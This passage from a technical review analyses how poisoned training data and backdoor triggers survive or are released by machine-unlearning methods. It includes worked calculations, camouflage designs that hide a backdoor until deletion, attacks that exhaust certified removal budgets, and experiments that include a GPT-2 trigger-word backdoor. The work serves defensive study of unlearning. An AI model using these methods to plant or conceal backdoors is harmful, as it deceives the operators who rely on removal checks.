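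If no clean point contains the trigger, the retained loss depends on the trigger weight only through the quadratic penalty. The Newton removal step is therefore exact for this weight, even in logistic regression. So a trigger in a blank corner of an image, which is the attacker's best choice against the influence update, does not survive the Newton removal step.

The influence update has a surprisingly simple limit in this blank-feature case. Let $s=aw^*$ be the amount that the trigger adds to the score before removal, and let $p=\sigma(s)$. Using the balance between the poisons and the penalty, the Hessian simplifies to $\lambda(1+sp)$, and the update reduces the trigger's effect on the score by

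$$\frac{s}{1+sp}.$$

The update always reduces the trigger's contribution to the score by less than one, however many poisons there are and whatever the penalty. A trigger that added 5 to the score would still add 4.16 after the update. That trigger originally multiplied the odds by 148, and the update divides this factor by less than 2.72.

The attacker can compensate by planting more poisons. With a three-by-three patch and $\lambda=1$, the attacker needs about 83 trigger-only poisons for the trigger to add 5 to the score before the influence update, and about 228 for it to add 5 afterward.

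### When the Newton removal step also leaves a backdoor

The Newton step's error can help the attacker. Suppose 100 clean images naturally contain the trigger, perhaps because it is a common logo. Their other features give each a score of $-5$, which corresponds to a high probability of class $-1$. The attacker adds 110 similar images with the label $+1$. Many other clean images keep the other weights fixed, so only the trigger weight $w$ changes, with a penalty of $\tfrac12w^2$.

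Training raises the trigger weight to exactly 5. The table shows what happens to a new image that has the trigger and whose other features give a score of $-2$.

| Method | Trigger weight | Probability of the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 5.00 | 0.95 |
| Influence update | 3.97 | 0.88 |
| Newton removal step | 2.88 | 0.71 |
| Retraining | −0.43 | 0.08 |

The Newton removal step is now much too short because it treats the curvature as constant. At a trigger weight of 5, each of the 100 clean images has a total score of zero, where logistic curvature is highest. The retained Hessian is 26 there but drops to about 1.4 at the retrained weights.

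This attack would be harder to hide than one on a blank feature. It requires more poisons than the 100 clean images with the trigger, and before removal it makes the model's predictions on all of those images uncertain. After the Newton removal step, the model classifies them correctly again, with a probability of only 0.11 for the attacker's label. The remaining backdoor affects images that the model already classified with less confidence.

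In linear regression no such attack is possible, because the Newton removal step is exact if training reached its minimum.

### What a check on the residual would catch

The gradient residual limits how much of a backdoor can remain. The penalty gives the retained loss a curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, so

$$\bigl|v^\top(\hat w-w_R)\bigr|\le\frac{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}{\lambda},$$

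where $u$ is the residual and $\lambda$ is the total penalty on the retained data. With a trigger of length 1, a penalty of 1 and the earlier removal budget of 0.23, the surviving backdoor can add at most 0.23 to the score. This multiplies the odds of the attacker's label by at most 1.26. The limit is looser for a weaker penalty, or if the attacker can use a larger trigger once the model is in use.

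Both logistic examples far exceed this budget. The Newton removal step leaves a residual of about 2.9 in the first and 13.6 in the second. In the first example, Guo and colleagues' upper bound on the residual would be about 69. The operator would have to retrain under either figure, and retraining removes the backdoor.

As in the taxi example, the check fails if the operator combines this bound with the influence update. In the ridge example, the bound is zero but the true residual is 0.81, so the operator would certify a model that still has 90% of its trigger weight.

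The same can happen in logistic regression. Suppose 90 poisons use a trigger of size 1 on a blank feature, and the penalty is 1. The influence update lowers the trigger weight from 3.28 to 2.49, and the probability of the attacker's label falls only from 0.96 to 0.92. None of the retained points contains the trigger, so the update does not change their scores, and Guo and colleagues' bound is again zero. The true residual is 2.49, more than ten times the budget.

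Marchant and colleagues suggest that their attack might prevent proper erasure or leave the model in an unpredictable state when the unlearning method never retrains. They did not test whether backdoors survive.

### What limits the attacker

In linear regression, for the trigger to still close half the gap to the target label after the influence update, the total curvature on the trigger, $ka^2$, must be at least $2.41\lambda$. Without any removal, $ka^2=\lambda$ would be enough, so the attacker needs about 2.4 times as many poisons. That is a modest increase if fake accounts or scraped web pages are cheap.

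Limiting the size of the features can raise the number of poisons needed by much more. With a total penalty of 10 and a three-by-three patch of full brightness, three poisons are enough to meet the condition. If the operator instead rescales every image to a length of 1, as Guo and colleagues' bounds require, and the patch accounts for 9% of the image's squared length, the attacker needs 269 poisons at the same penalty. An operator who weakens the penalty to restore accuracy after rescaling would lose some of this protection.

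A stronger penalty raises the required number of poisons in direct proportion, though at a cost in accuracy.

Control over labels matters too. An attacker who can add the trigger to images of one class and label them as another creates a large gap between the label and the score from the images' other features, which the trigger can then fill. If the labels must be correct, the attacker has to use images from the target class, which the model already scores close to their label. With a label of 1 and an average score of 0.8 from the other features, even a perfectly learned trigger adds only 0.2 on average. Making the other features look less like the target class would widen the gap, but the limit on how much the attacker may change each image restricts this.

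### Has anyone built such an attack?

No published attack appears to optimise a backdoor to survive an influence update in a linear or logistic model. The calculations above show that such backdoors can exist, but not how often an attack would succeed on real data or whether an operator would notice the poisons first.

The closest work is *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026), which attacks graph neural networks. These models classify items in a network, such as the users of a social media site. The attacker adds fake accounts, waits for the model to train on them and then asks for their deletion. As in the two-level problem above, the attacker chooses the accounts' features and connections by optimising against the model after unlearning, but aims to ruin the model's accuracy instead of preserving a backdoor.

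During this optimisation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the real unlearning method with a single gradient step, which is easy to differentiate. The attack still worked against an influence-function method. On Citeseer, a standard network of scientific papers, removing the fake papers lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 20.7%. When there were no fake papers, unlearning lowered it only from 73.6% to 72.0%. An attacker therefore does not need to reproduce the removal formula exactly to exploit its errors, at least when the goal is general damage. A backdoor needs a more specific error to survive, so this rough substitute might not be good enough.

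Other researchers have designed backdoors that use unlearning. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the attacker simulates training and unlearning on a substitute model to create a backdoor that stays inactive until the operator removes a set of camouflage points. The poisons stay in the training data, so even perfect removal of the camouflage could activate the backdoor. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) has the opposite aim, a backdoor that unlearning erases completely so that the attacker leaves no trace.

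*InstantForget* (2026) directly shows an attacker defeating a known removal rule, though the rule is very different. The method does not change the weights. It resets the internal features of inputs that seem to contain a trigger. In one test, the attacker trained the model to keep the features of triggered inputs close to those of clean ones. The attack success rate stayed at 99.6% on average, even though the method still flagged many of the triggered inputs. This attacker controlled the whole training process and so had much more power than one who can only plant data.

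Backdoors can also survive approximate removal when nobody designed them to. In *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026), a fast approximate update reduced a backdoor's success rate only from 84% to 71%, while the rate with the slow reference method was 10%. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods for deep networks. Even with the complete set of poisons to forget, none of the methods could undo every type of attack tested.

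## What have experiments found after poisons were removed?

Researchers who removed planted data from trained models have found the kind of leftover effect that the formulas predict. Given the complete forget set, the influence update leaves most of a planted feature's weight in place, while the Newton removal step clears it. Unlearning methods for neural networks also often leave some of the planted data's effect behind. Almost none of these experimenters designed their poisons to withstand a particular removal rule, so a deliberate attacker could probably make poisons that survive removal better. In other experiments, the operator knows only some of the poisons, and even retraining fails because of incomplete detection rather than a flaw in the update.

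### A planted feature in logistic regression

The closest experimental counterpart to a linear backdoor is the feature injection test of Izzo and colleagues, which measures the share of a planted feature's weight that remains after an update. In the logistic version, the points to be deleted are all from the positive class, and the planted feature equals 1 in those points and 0 in all others. It acts like a one-pixel trigger in a blank part of an image.

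Izzo and colleagues ran the test on synthetic data with 5,000 points and 1,000 features. They varied the number of deleted points and the share of features that were non-zero. The table gives the share of the planted weight that remained, as the median of ten trials.

| Points deleted | Update | 50% of features non-zero | 10% non-zero | 5% non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Influence | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
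| 25 | Projective residual | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 25 | Newton removal step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | Influence | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 50 | Projective residual | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 50 | Newton removal step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | Influence | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 100 | Projective residual | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | Newton removal step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Newton removal step was certain to give zeros, because it is exact when the trigger feature is blank in every clean point. The test therefore confirms the algebra but does not cover the harder case where clean points also carry the trigger.

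The influence update left about four fifths of the weight in every setting. If the deleted points had contained only the planted feature, then by the formula for a blank feature in logistic regression, a feature that kept 0.82 of its weight would have added 4.6 to the score before the update and about 3.8 after it. It would still multiply the odds of the positive class by about 43, down from about 100.

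Here, unlike on the Yelp reviews, measuring the overall distance from the retrained weights would have revealed the problem. The influence update left 77% to 86% of that distance, while the Newton removal step left 1% to 9%.

Izzo and colleagues planted the feature to compare updates and did not tune it against any of them. The attack was also weak by some standards, since 25 points are 0.5% of the data.

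### When the projective update clears the planted feature

In the same table, the projective residual update ranges from nearly useless to perfect, and most of the variation comes from how many of the available directions the deleted points span. In this synthetic data, the deleted points all use the same subset of the features, plus the planted one. If 5% of 1,000 features are non-zero, the deleted points use about 51 features in total. A hundred such points span every direction available to them, so the projection loses nothing relevant to the planted weight. Twenty-five points span only about half of those directions.

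If the deleted points spread evenly over those directions, the share of the planted weight that remains should be roughly 1 − k/d, where k is the number of deleted points and d is the number of features they use. Izzo and colleagues also ran the test with linear regression, using 15,000 points and 1,500 features, and their averages fit this rule closely.

| Points deleted | Features in use | Share left, by the rule | Share left, measured |
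|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 376 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 151 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 76 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 151 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 76 | 0 | 0.00 |

The rule assumes that the planted feature varies from point to point like the others, as it did in the linear version. The projection removes a trigger more easily when it has the same strength in every poison. In the logistic version, where the planted feature always equalled 1, the update did somewhat better than the rule predicted. Either way, a few poisons that use many different features are the hardest for this update to remove.

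The influence update also did badly in linear regression, leaving between 76% and 109% of the planted weight in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, the weight after the update averaged 2.3 times the original. Izzo and colleagues attribute this to poor numerical stability.

The influence update also did worse when the deleted points were unusually large. After 100 ordinary points were deleted, it left 14% of the distance to the retrained weights. Multiplying the features and labels of those points by 10 before training raised this to 90%, and multiplying them by 100 raised it to 99%. An attacker who can plant points ten times the normal size can therefore spoil the update without any optimisation, unless the operator rescales or rejects such points first.

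### Wrong labels instead of triggers

Some poisons have a wrong label but no trigger. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested a mislabelled image of a truck or car by comparing the estimated and true effects of removing it. They did not use an updated model, so the result concerns the size of the step, not whether an attack survives. They offer it as an example of a simple poison that a search based on influence estimates could miss and the rescaled version would catch.

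In one of their tests of correcting data, Warnecke and colleagues flipped some of an image classifier's training labels, which lowered its accuracy, and then corrected the labels instead of deleting the images. This is much easier for the influence update than removing a backdoor. In linear and logistic regression, correcting a label leaves the Hessian at the old weights unchanged, so the error that lets a backdoor survive does not arise. But their classifier was a neural network, where this argument holds only loosely, and the labels were not flipped to defeat the update.

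The same researchers have better evidence on logistic regression, though these tests involved no attacker. They fitted models to spam emails, Android malware, census records and diabetes data, then erased or overwrote sensitive features, such as personal names in the emails. On three of the four datasets, the influence update left about a tenth of the gradient residual left by the alternatives, which included further training on the corrected data. The update can therefore outperform the alternatives on ordinary corrections and still fail on a planted feature.

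Influence-function unlearning has done much worse in large networks. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods, including both of Warnecke and colleagues' updates, on the image classifier ResNet-18. One test required removing all 5,000 training images of one class. A network retrained without those images never recognised the class. After the first-order update, the network still recognised 5.6% of the deleted images, and after the second-order update it recognised 100% of them. The second-order update also barely changed accuracy on new images, from 93.24% to 93.21%, which suggests that it barely changed the network's parameters.

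That test had no poisons, but Li and colleagues ran another in which the forget set consisted of poisons. They found that success varied greatly with the type of attack. A large network's Hessian is too big to invert, so the second-order update has to rely on an approximation. Its failure in such a network is therefore stronger evidence about that approximation than about the formula for a linear model.

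### Neural networks with every poison identified

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisons and up to 10% of the original training time. They used a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 small photographs and GPT-2, a language model, trained further on 25,000 film reviews. Their poisons were of four kinds:

- Indiscriminate poisons lower the model's accuracy on everything. The attacker picks the weights of a bad model and shapes the poisons so that training settles there.
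- Targeted poisons make the model misclassify one chosen image.
- Backdoor poisons make GPT-2 give the wrong verdict on reviews that contain a trigger word, here "Disney". The training data had 355 such reviews, and the attacker flipped their labels.
- Gaussian poisons are images or reviews with a little random noise added. They do no harm, but the experimenter keeps a record of the noise and can test whether the model still depends on it.

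None of the eight methods uses an inverse Hessian. Most either continue training on the retained data (updating all layers or only the last few) or raise the loss on the forget set. One, SCRUB, trains the model to keep its old outputs on the retained data and change them on the forget set. Another, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set.

The outcome against indiscriminate poisons depended heavily on the method. The table shows accuracy on new photographs when 2.5% of the training images were poisoned.

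| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before any removal | 69.6% |
| Retrained without the poisons | 89.2% |
| Further training on retained data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 10.0% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Retraining only the last layers made the results worse, presumably because the earlier layers had also learned from the poisons. The paper's text describes SCRUB as failing completely against indiscriminate poisons, but that is hard to reconcile with a rise from 69.6% to 84.2%.

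Further training did well here but left the Gaussian poisons in place. Pawelczyk and colleagues set their test to wrongly flag 1% of fresh noise samples. It flagged 2.8% of the noise in the poisoned photographs both before removal and after further training. Adding noise during that training lowered the figure to 1.5%. Most of the methods had appeared to work under a common privacy test, which checks whether the model's loss on a deleted point is suspiciously low.

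None of the methods tried against the "Disney" backdoor removed it. There is less evidence on targeted poisons, because that attack worked on only about 29% of the images the researchers chose as targets, and removal could be tested only on those images.

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe their poisons as independent of the unlearning method, so their experiments include no poison designed to survive removal. Marchant and colleagues' earlier attack, which Pawelczyk and colleagues describe as optimised against influence functions on convex models, aims to make removal require more computation. It has no trigger, so Pawelczyk and colleagues are mistaken in calling it a backdoor attack. The field still lacks an experiment with a backdoor optimised in this way.

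Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that influence-function methods could reduce the harm to graph neural networks from false connections that an attacker had added to the graph.

### An influence-based update against a federated backdoor

*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* is the only study here that applies an influence-based update to a trigger backdoor. It uses federated learning, in which several parties, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. One client in ten was malicious and poisoned half of its data over 20 rounds of training. The update reduced the attack success rate from 84.35% to 71.37%, compared with 9.64% after retraining. With ten classes, the retrained model's rate is about what a model with no backdoor would give, so the update left roughly five sixths of the backdoor's effect.

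This is weak evidence for the shortfall that the linear formulas predict. The model was a neural network, and the description of the backdoor test does not specify its architecture. The method also limits each client's correction to 1% of the length of the weight vector, and the server then multiplies it by the client's share of the data, which was about a tenth. The weights could therefore move by only about 0.1% of their length, however large a correction the formula gave. This limit could explain the poor result even if the Hessian had no error.

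The method as printed also steps in the wrong direction, subtracting the inverse Hessian times the forget set's gradient when deletion requires adding it. If the code followed the paper, the update would have made the model fit the poisons better, and the fall in attack success would need another explanation. In the main text, removing the cap lowers accuracy to 65.23%, but the corresponding table gives 70.99%.

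The attacker used an ordinary backdoor and did not adapt it to the update. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* does not claim that the method is robust against an attacker who does. It recommends using the method as a first response, which takes 4.3 seconds, and retraining later, which took 31 minutes.

### Two explanations, tested on linear models

To find out why removal fails, Pawelczyk and colleagues turned to regression models, whose retrained weights are unique. They had two hypotheses.

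One explanation for poisons surviving unlearning is that they move the model further than ordinary data do, so undoing them takes more steps than the time limit allows. In a ten-class logistic regression fitted to features from a clean ResNet-18, removing 384 poisons from the 50,000 training points and retraining moved the weights much further than removing 384 random clean points did. This held for both indiscriminate and targeted poisons.

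The other explanation is that poisons move the model in directions that clean data hardly affect, so further training on clean data cannot undo the change. To test this, they used linear regression on 10,000 synthetic points with 1,000 features, of which only the first 50 carried much information. They added 1,000 indiscriminate poisons and, for comparison, removed 3,200 clean points, a number chosen to move the weights equally far. For the poisons, each training step on clean data moved the weights nearly at right angles to the direction they needed to go.

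A blank trigger is the extreme case of this, because only the penalty shrinks its weight. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty of 0.0005 in their neural network experiments. In a linear model, one plain gradient step with these settings would shrink the trigger weight by one part in two million. Their optimiser also used momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step and would raise the shrinkage to about one part in 200,000 per step. After 10,000 steps, about 95% of the trigger weight would remain.

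Complete removal from linear and logistic models does not require gradients computed on the poisons themselves, although Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that it does. At the trained weights, the gradient of the loss on the retained data is the negative of the gradient on the poisons, so the Newton removal step can use either. Using the poisons' gradients also doesn't guarantee complete removal, since the influence update uses them and can still leave most of a backdoor.

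### Poisons that nobody found

In all the experiments so far, the operator knew every poison. After a real attack, the operator may find only some of them, and even a model retrained without those can learn the backdoor from the rest.

The formula for ridge regression shows that a backdoor can remain strong when the operator misses only a few poisons. With 150 poisons, a white patch of three by three pixels as the trigger, and an unscaled penalty of 1, the trigger closes 99.9% of the gap to the target label before removal. If the operator finds 80% of the poisons and retrains, the other 30 still close 99.6% of the gap, and a single missed poison would close 90%. A stronger penalty helps. At 1,000, finding 80% of the poisons lowers the figure from 57% to 21%.

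Experiments on neural networks have had similar results. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found that identifying 80% of the manipulated data was not enough to remove the backdoor, even by retraining without that data. They used BadNets-style patches as triggers and had not adapted them to any unlearning method.

Selective synaptic dampening did better in their tests with incomplete lists, though it only partly succeeded. It can do better because it shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known poisons than to the rest of the data, rather than imitating retraining. If the undiscovered poisons use the same trigger, they depend on the same weights, so the method can weaken the backdoor for all of them. However, when Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it on Gaussian poisons, it failed even with the complete list. They suggest that their attacks are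 more adversarial. Another likely reason is that random noise, unlike a patch, has no common pattern for the method to target.

A better approach might be to find the missing poisons. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from a single input that the model got wrong because of the attack. It estimates how much each training point influenced that prediction, applies transformations that break the link between the input and the poisons, and estimates again. Training points whose influence collapses are suspected poisons, which the operator can then remove by retraining or by another method. The experiments used existing attacks on image classifiers that were not designed to evade this search.

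Searches that score training points one at a time can miss poisons that come in groups. In the earlier ridge example with nine identical poisons, the trigger weight was 0.90. Removing one poison and retraining lowered it only to 0.89, so each poison looks almost harmless, although together they account for the whole backdoor. With only one poison, removing it would have lowered the trigger weight from 0.50 to 0. The leverage correction of Rubinstein and Hopkins does not solve this, because it correctly gives the effect of removing one copy, and that effect is small. *Delta-Influence* avoids part of the problem by looking for a change in influence instead of a large value.

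*Influence-based Attributions Can Be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that someone can also falsify influence scores on purpose. It tests logistic regressions, some on features from a neural network and some on standard tabular data. The attacker trains a model that predicts about as well as an honestly trained one but gives training points misleading scores. The attack is designed around the influence formula, but it targets the ranking of data points, not removal. It also requires control over training, which someone who can only plant data does not have. An operator who trains the model and checks that its gradient is zero has less to fear from this attack than one who receives the weights from somebody else.

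## Can the attacker turn the removal procedure itself into the weapon?

An attacker can do harm even when the operator's removal method works as intended. A certified method must retrain once its error bound exceeds the removal budget, so an attacker can plant points that force it to retrain repeatedly. An attacker can also plant a backdoor along with points that hide it, then activate the backdoor by asking the operator to delete those points. The evidence on forced retraining comes from logistic regression. Most of the evidence on backdoors activated by deletion comes from deep networks, but simple algebra shows that they also work in linear models.

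### Poisons that use up the removal budget

In the slow-down attack of Marchant and colleagues, the attacker controls some of the users, perhaps through fake accounts, and has them contribute training data and later ask the operator to erase it. The operator uses Guo and colleagues' certified method. The attacker alters genuine images to maximize the method's data-dependent bound, which is proportional to $\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert X\Delta\rVert$ for a removal step $\Delta$.

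An attacker can lengthen the removal step by altering an image so that the model misclassifies it, which increases the image's gradient. Shifting brightness to pixels that vary little in the other images makes the inverse Hessian stretch that gradient further. Brightening the whole image does not help, because the operator rescales every input to a length of 1.

The attacker must also keep the changes small enough to pass an occasional manual check. Marchant and colleagues tested different limits on the size of the changes, using a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights. They measured the retrain interval, which is the number of deletion requests the operator can handle before the first retraining. With unaltered images, the interval was 131. It fell to 72 when the attacker could change each image by up to the equivalent of turning four of its 784 pixels from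 black to white, and to 8 when the limit was the equivalent of 39 pixels. With no limit it was 3.5, but the images no longer looked like digits.

The attack takes little time to compute. Maximising the full product took 39 seconds and gave an interval of 7.0. Maximising only the length of $\Delta$, which ignores the poisons' effect on the trained model, took 9 seconds and gave an interval of 8.15. Marchant and colleagues used this shortcut in most of their experiments.

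### How much more often the operator retrains

The next table gives results for four datasets, with the 39-pixel limit for the digits and an equivalent limit for the others. The certificate used $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the noise level was $\sigma=10$, and the ridge penalty was $\lambda=0.001$, scaled by the number of points. The retrain intervals come from tests with 20 to 50 poisons, well under 1% of the training data. The last two columns come from a longer test with 500 deletion requests.

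| Dataset | Retrain interval, no attack | Retrain interval, attack | Requests causing retraining, no attack | Requests causing retraining, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threes and eights (Binary-MNIST) | 132 | 8.15 | 0.66% | 7.69% |
| All ten digits (MNIST) | 71.6 | 18.5 | 1.27% | 4.43% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 119 | 38.9 | 0.78% | 2.18% |
| Human activity from phone sensors | 42.2 | 8.95 | 2.37% | 9.37% |

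The poisons hardly affected accuracy, so the operator would see no warning in the model's predictions. In the shorter test, accuracy was the same to three decimal places on the three image datasets and fell from 83.8% to 83.6% on the activity data.

On the threes and eights, removing each poison used about 16 times as much of the budget as removing an ordinary image. The bound grows with the square of the removal step's length, so the step for a poison only had to be about four times as long.

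Marchant and colleagues' update uses the full-data Hessian, which makes little difference here. With about 12,000 images of length 1 and this penalty, no image has a leverage above about 2%. The Newton removal step would therefore be at most about 2% longer than their update, and the attack should work about as well against the Newton step.

The penalty and the noise level matter much more. The table shows the retrain interval on the threes and eights with and without the attack, and the model's accuracy before any deletions.

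| Penalty $\lambda$ (scaled by number of points) | Interval at $\sigma=1$ | Accuracy | Interval at $\sigma=10$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3.58 → 0.07 | 96.2% | 0 → 0 | 91.9% |
| 0.0001 | 5.80 → 0 | 96.8% | 9.32 → 0.27 | 93.2% |
| 0.001 | 16.4 → 0.22 | 95.8% | 132 → 8.15 | 95.4% |
| 0.01 | 188 → 48.4 | 92.6% | 1,640 → 512 | 92.6% |

With $\sigma=1$ and any of the three weaker penalties, the first poisoned request usually triggers retraining. The strongest penalty withstands the attack much better but lowers accuracy by about three percentage points. More noise usually helps because it increases the budget. It does not help with the weakest penalty, probably because the noise then pushes the weights so far that even ordinary removals have large error bounds.

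### A computing cost instead of a surviving backdoor

As the earlier logistic examples showed, a certificate stops a backdoor from surviving by forcing the operator to retrain, as long as the operator uses the retained-data Hessian. But the attacker can exploit this forced retraining to waste the operator's computing time.

At worst, the attacker can force a retraining at every request, which an operator without an unlearning method would do anyway. With Guo and colleagues' timings for threes and eights and the retraining rates above, the average request would take roughly 0.14 seconds without the attack and 1.24 seconds with it. That is almost nine times as long, but still about a thirteenth of the time needed to retrain at every request. With $\sigma=1$ and the same penalty, the attack raised the share of requests that caused retraining from 5.65% to 53.6%, so more than half of the time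 saved by unlearning would be lost.

An extra retraining is a nuisance for an operator with a small logistic regression, but it matters more for one with millions of records and a legal duty to erase data promptly. Linear regression avoids the problem because its exact removal step never uses up the budget.

### A backdoor that deletion releases

In the other attack, the attacker wants the operator to carry out the deletion correctly. The attacker plants backdoor poisons together with camouflage points, which cancel the poisons' effect during training, so the trained model seems normal. The attacker then asks the operator to erase only the camouflage points. Erasing them leaves the poisons in the retained data and activates the backdoor.

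A small change to the earlier ridge regression example shows this. To the nine trigger-only poisons labelled $+1$, the attacker adds nine camouflage points with the same trigger but labelled $-1$. The two groups push the trigger weight equally in opposite directions, so it stays at zero after training. The table below shows the effect of deleting the camouflage points with an unscaled penalty of 1. The last column is for a logistic regression with the same points and penalty.

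| Method | Trigger weight, ridge regression | Probability of the attacker's label, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0 | 0.50 |
| Influence update | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Rescaled influence | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Newton removal step | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Retraining | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The methods rank in the reverse of their order when the operator was removing the backdoor poisons. The influence update again changes the model too little, but here that error weakens the backdoor. More accurate updates leave the backdoor stronger, and retraining leaves it at full strength.

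A certificate doesn't help either. In the logistic example, Guo and colleagues' bound for the batch would be about 4.3, far above the earlier budget of 0.23, so the operator would retrain and release a model with the full backdoor. If the budget were large enough to avoid retraining, the certificate would make a backdoor almost certain in the unlearned model too. For example, if retraining produces a backdoored model 99% of the time, then at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$ the unlearned model would lack the backdoor at most 2.7% of the time.

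### Camouflage with correct labels

The operator could easily find identical inputs with opposite labels. In a less obvious kind of camouflage, the attacker adds the trigger to ordinary images but keeps their correct labels. Training on these images makes the model ignore the trigger.

In ridge regression, such images dilute the backdoor instead of cancelling it. Suppose the trigger is a 3×3 white patch and the penalty is 1. The attacker adds the patch to 15 images of class $-1$ and labels them $+1$, then adds it to another 30 images of class $-1$ without changing their labels. If the clean data fix the other weights so that images of this class score $-1$, adding the patch to a new one raises its score only to $-0.33$, so the model still classifies it correctly. After the operator deletes the 30 images and retrains, the patch raises the score to $0.99$, close to the attacker's label of $+1$.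 Using the influence update instead of retraining would raise it only to $0.11$, still enough to change the predicted class.

In this example, the attacker therefore needs more camouflage images than backdoor poisons. With fewer, the patch would change the prediction before any deletion.

### Evidence from a convex model

The best experimental evidence on convex models is in *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023). The attack has no trigger and aims to make the model misclassify one particular test image after the deletion. *Hidden Poison* suggests that an attacker could use this to get an embarrassing picture of a politician past a content filter just before an election.

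The attacked model was a linear support vector machine trained to tell animals from machines in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs. The attacker used 100 poisons and either 100 or 200 camouflage images, and could change each pixel by at most 8 or 16 steps out of 255. The operator fulfilled the deletion request by retraining from scratch.

One kind of camouflage was a copy of each poison with the opposite label. In a support vector machine, the loss on a point falls linearly as its score moves towards the correct label, and reaches zero once the model classifies the point correctly by a set margin. If a poison's score is within the margin, its copy cancels its gradient exactly. In ridge and logistic regression, the pair instead pulls the score towards zero.

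The other kind used correctly labeled images, which the attacker altered so that their gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient for classifying the target image correctly. Training on them therefore counteracted the poisons.

| Camouflage | Largest change per pixel | Poisons worked | Camouflage hid working poisons | Whole attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite labels | 8 | 70% | 71.5% | 50% |
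| Opposite labels | 16 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Matched gradients | 8 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Matched gradients | 16 | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Stronger poisons worked more often but were harder to hide. Accuracy on other images stayed between 81.6% and 81.8%. The percentages are rough because Di and colleagues typically ran each setting only three to ten times. An attacker can also test the attack beforehand and use only a set of points that works.

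In deep networks, the same approach hid working poisons at least 70% of the time for four network designs, but only about 30% for two others. These experiments and the ridge example are strong evidence that the attack would work with a trigger in logistic regression, though none of these researchers tested that combination.

### Influence functions as a tool for the attacker

*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) uses influence functions to strengthen the camouflage for a trigger backdoor. Each camouflage image starts with the trigger and its correct label. The attacker then estimates how a small change to the image would alter the trained model's loss on the backdoor poisons. The estimate multiplies the gradient of the loss on the poisons, the inverse Hessian, and the rate at which the camouflage image's own gradient changes with its pixels. Adjusting the pixels to raise the poisons' loss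 makes the model less responsive to the trigger. No pixel value changes by more than 2 out of 255.

All the tests used deep networks, where influence estimates are unreliable, but the attacker only needs a useful direction for the changes. The table shows the attack success rate with a BadNets-style patch before and after the operator deleted the camouflage. PUMA and GBU are approximate unlearning methods; PUMA uses influence estimates and GBU uses gradients.

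| Dataset | Before deletion | Retraining | PUMA | GBU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.9% | 100% | 80.4% | 83.6% |
| MNIST | 29.4% | 100% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| Traffic signs | 22.2% | 99.9% | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 16.6% | 92.3% | 71.7% | 64.3% |

As in the linear example, retraining released more of the backdoor than the approximate methods. The comparison is imperfect because the results for PUMA and GBU also depend on the update size the operator chooses. SISA, the exact method that retrains only the affected shards, also released the backdoor almost completely. With three shards on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate rose from 12.3% to 99.98%.

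The attack does not work with every trigger. With one of the four types that Huang and colleagues tried, the success rate on traffic signs was only 5% even after retraining.

Better camouflage mainly helps the attacker before the deletion and when the operator uses an approximate method. Huang and colleagues compared their attack, UBA-Inf, with BAMU, an earlier attack from *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023). Before deletion, BAMU's trigger worked 36.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 90.1% of the time on MNIST, where the camouflage hid almost nothing. After retraining, both attacks succeeded 100% of the time on both datasets. After approximate unlearning with PUMA on CIFAR-10, BAMU succeeded 50.1% of the time and UBA-Inf 80.4%.

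Choosing when to release the backdoor also helps the attacker if the operator keeps training the model on new data, which gradually weakens a backdoor. In Huang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% within about 20 passes over the data. A backdoor released by deletion took about 80 passes after its release to fall that far.

### Choosing which genuine points to delete

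Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, tried to create a backdoor without planting any altered data. The attacker contributes some genuine training data and later asks for a small part of it to be deleted. The attacker uses optimisation to choose the points to delete and design the trigger at the same time, so that the unlearned model assigns the attacker's chosen label to images with the trigger but still classifies ordinary images well.

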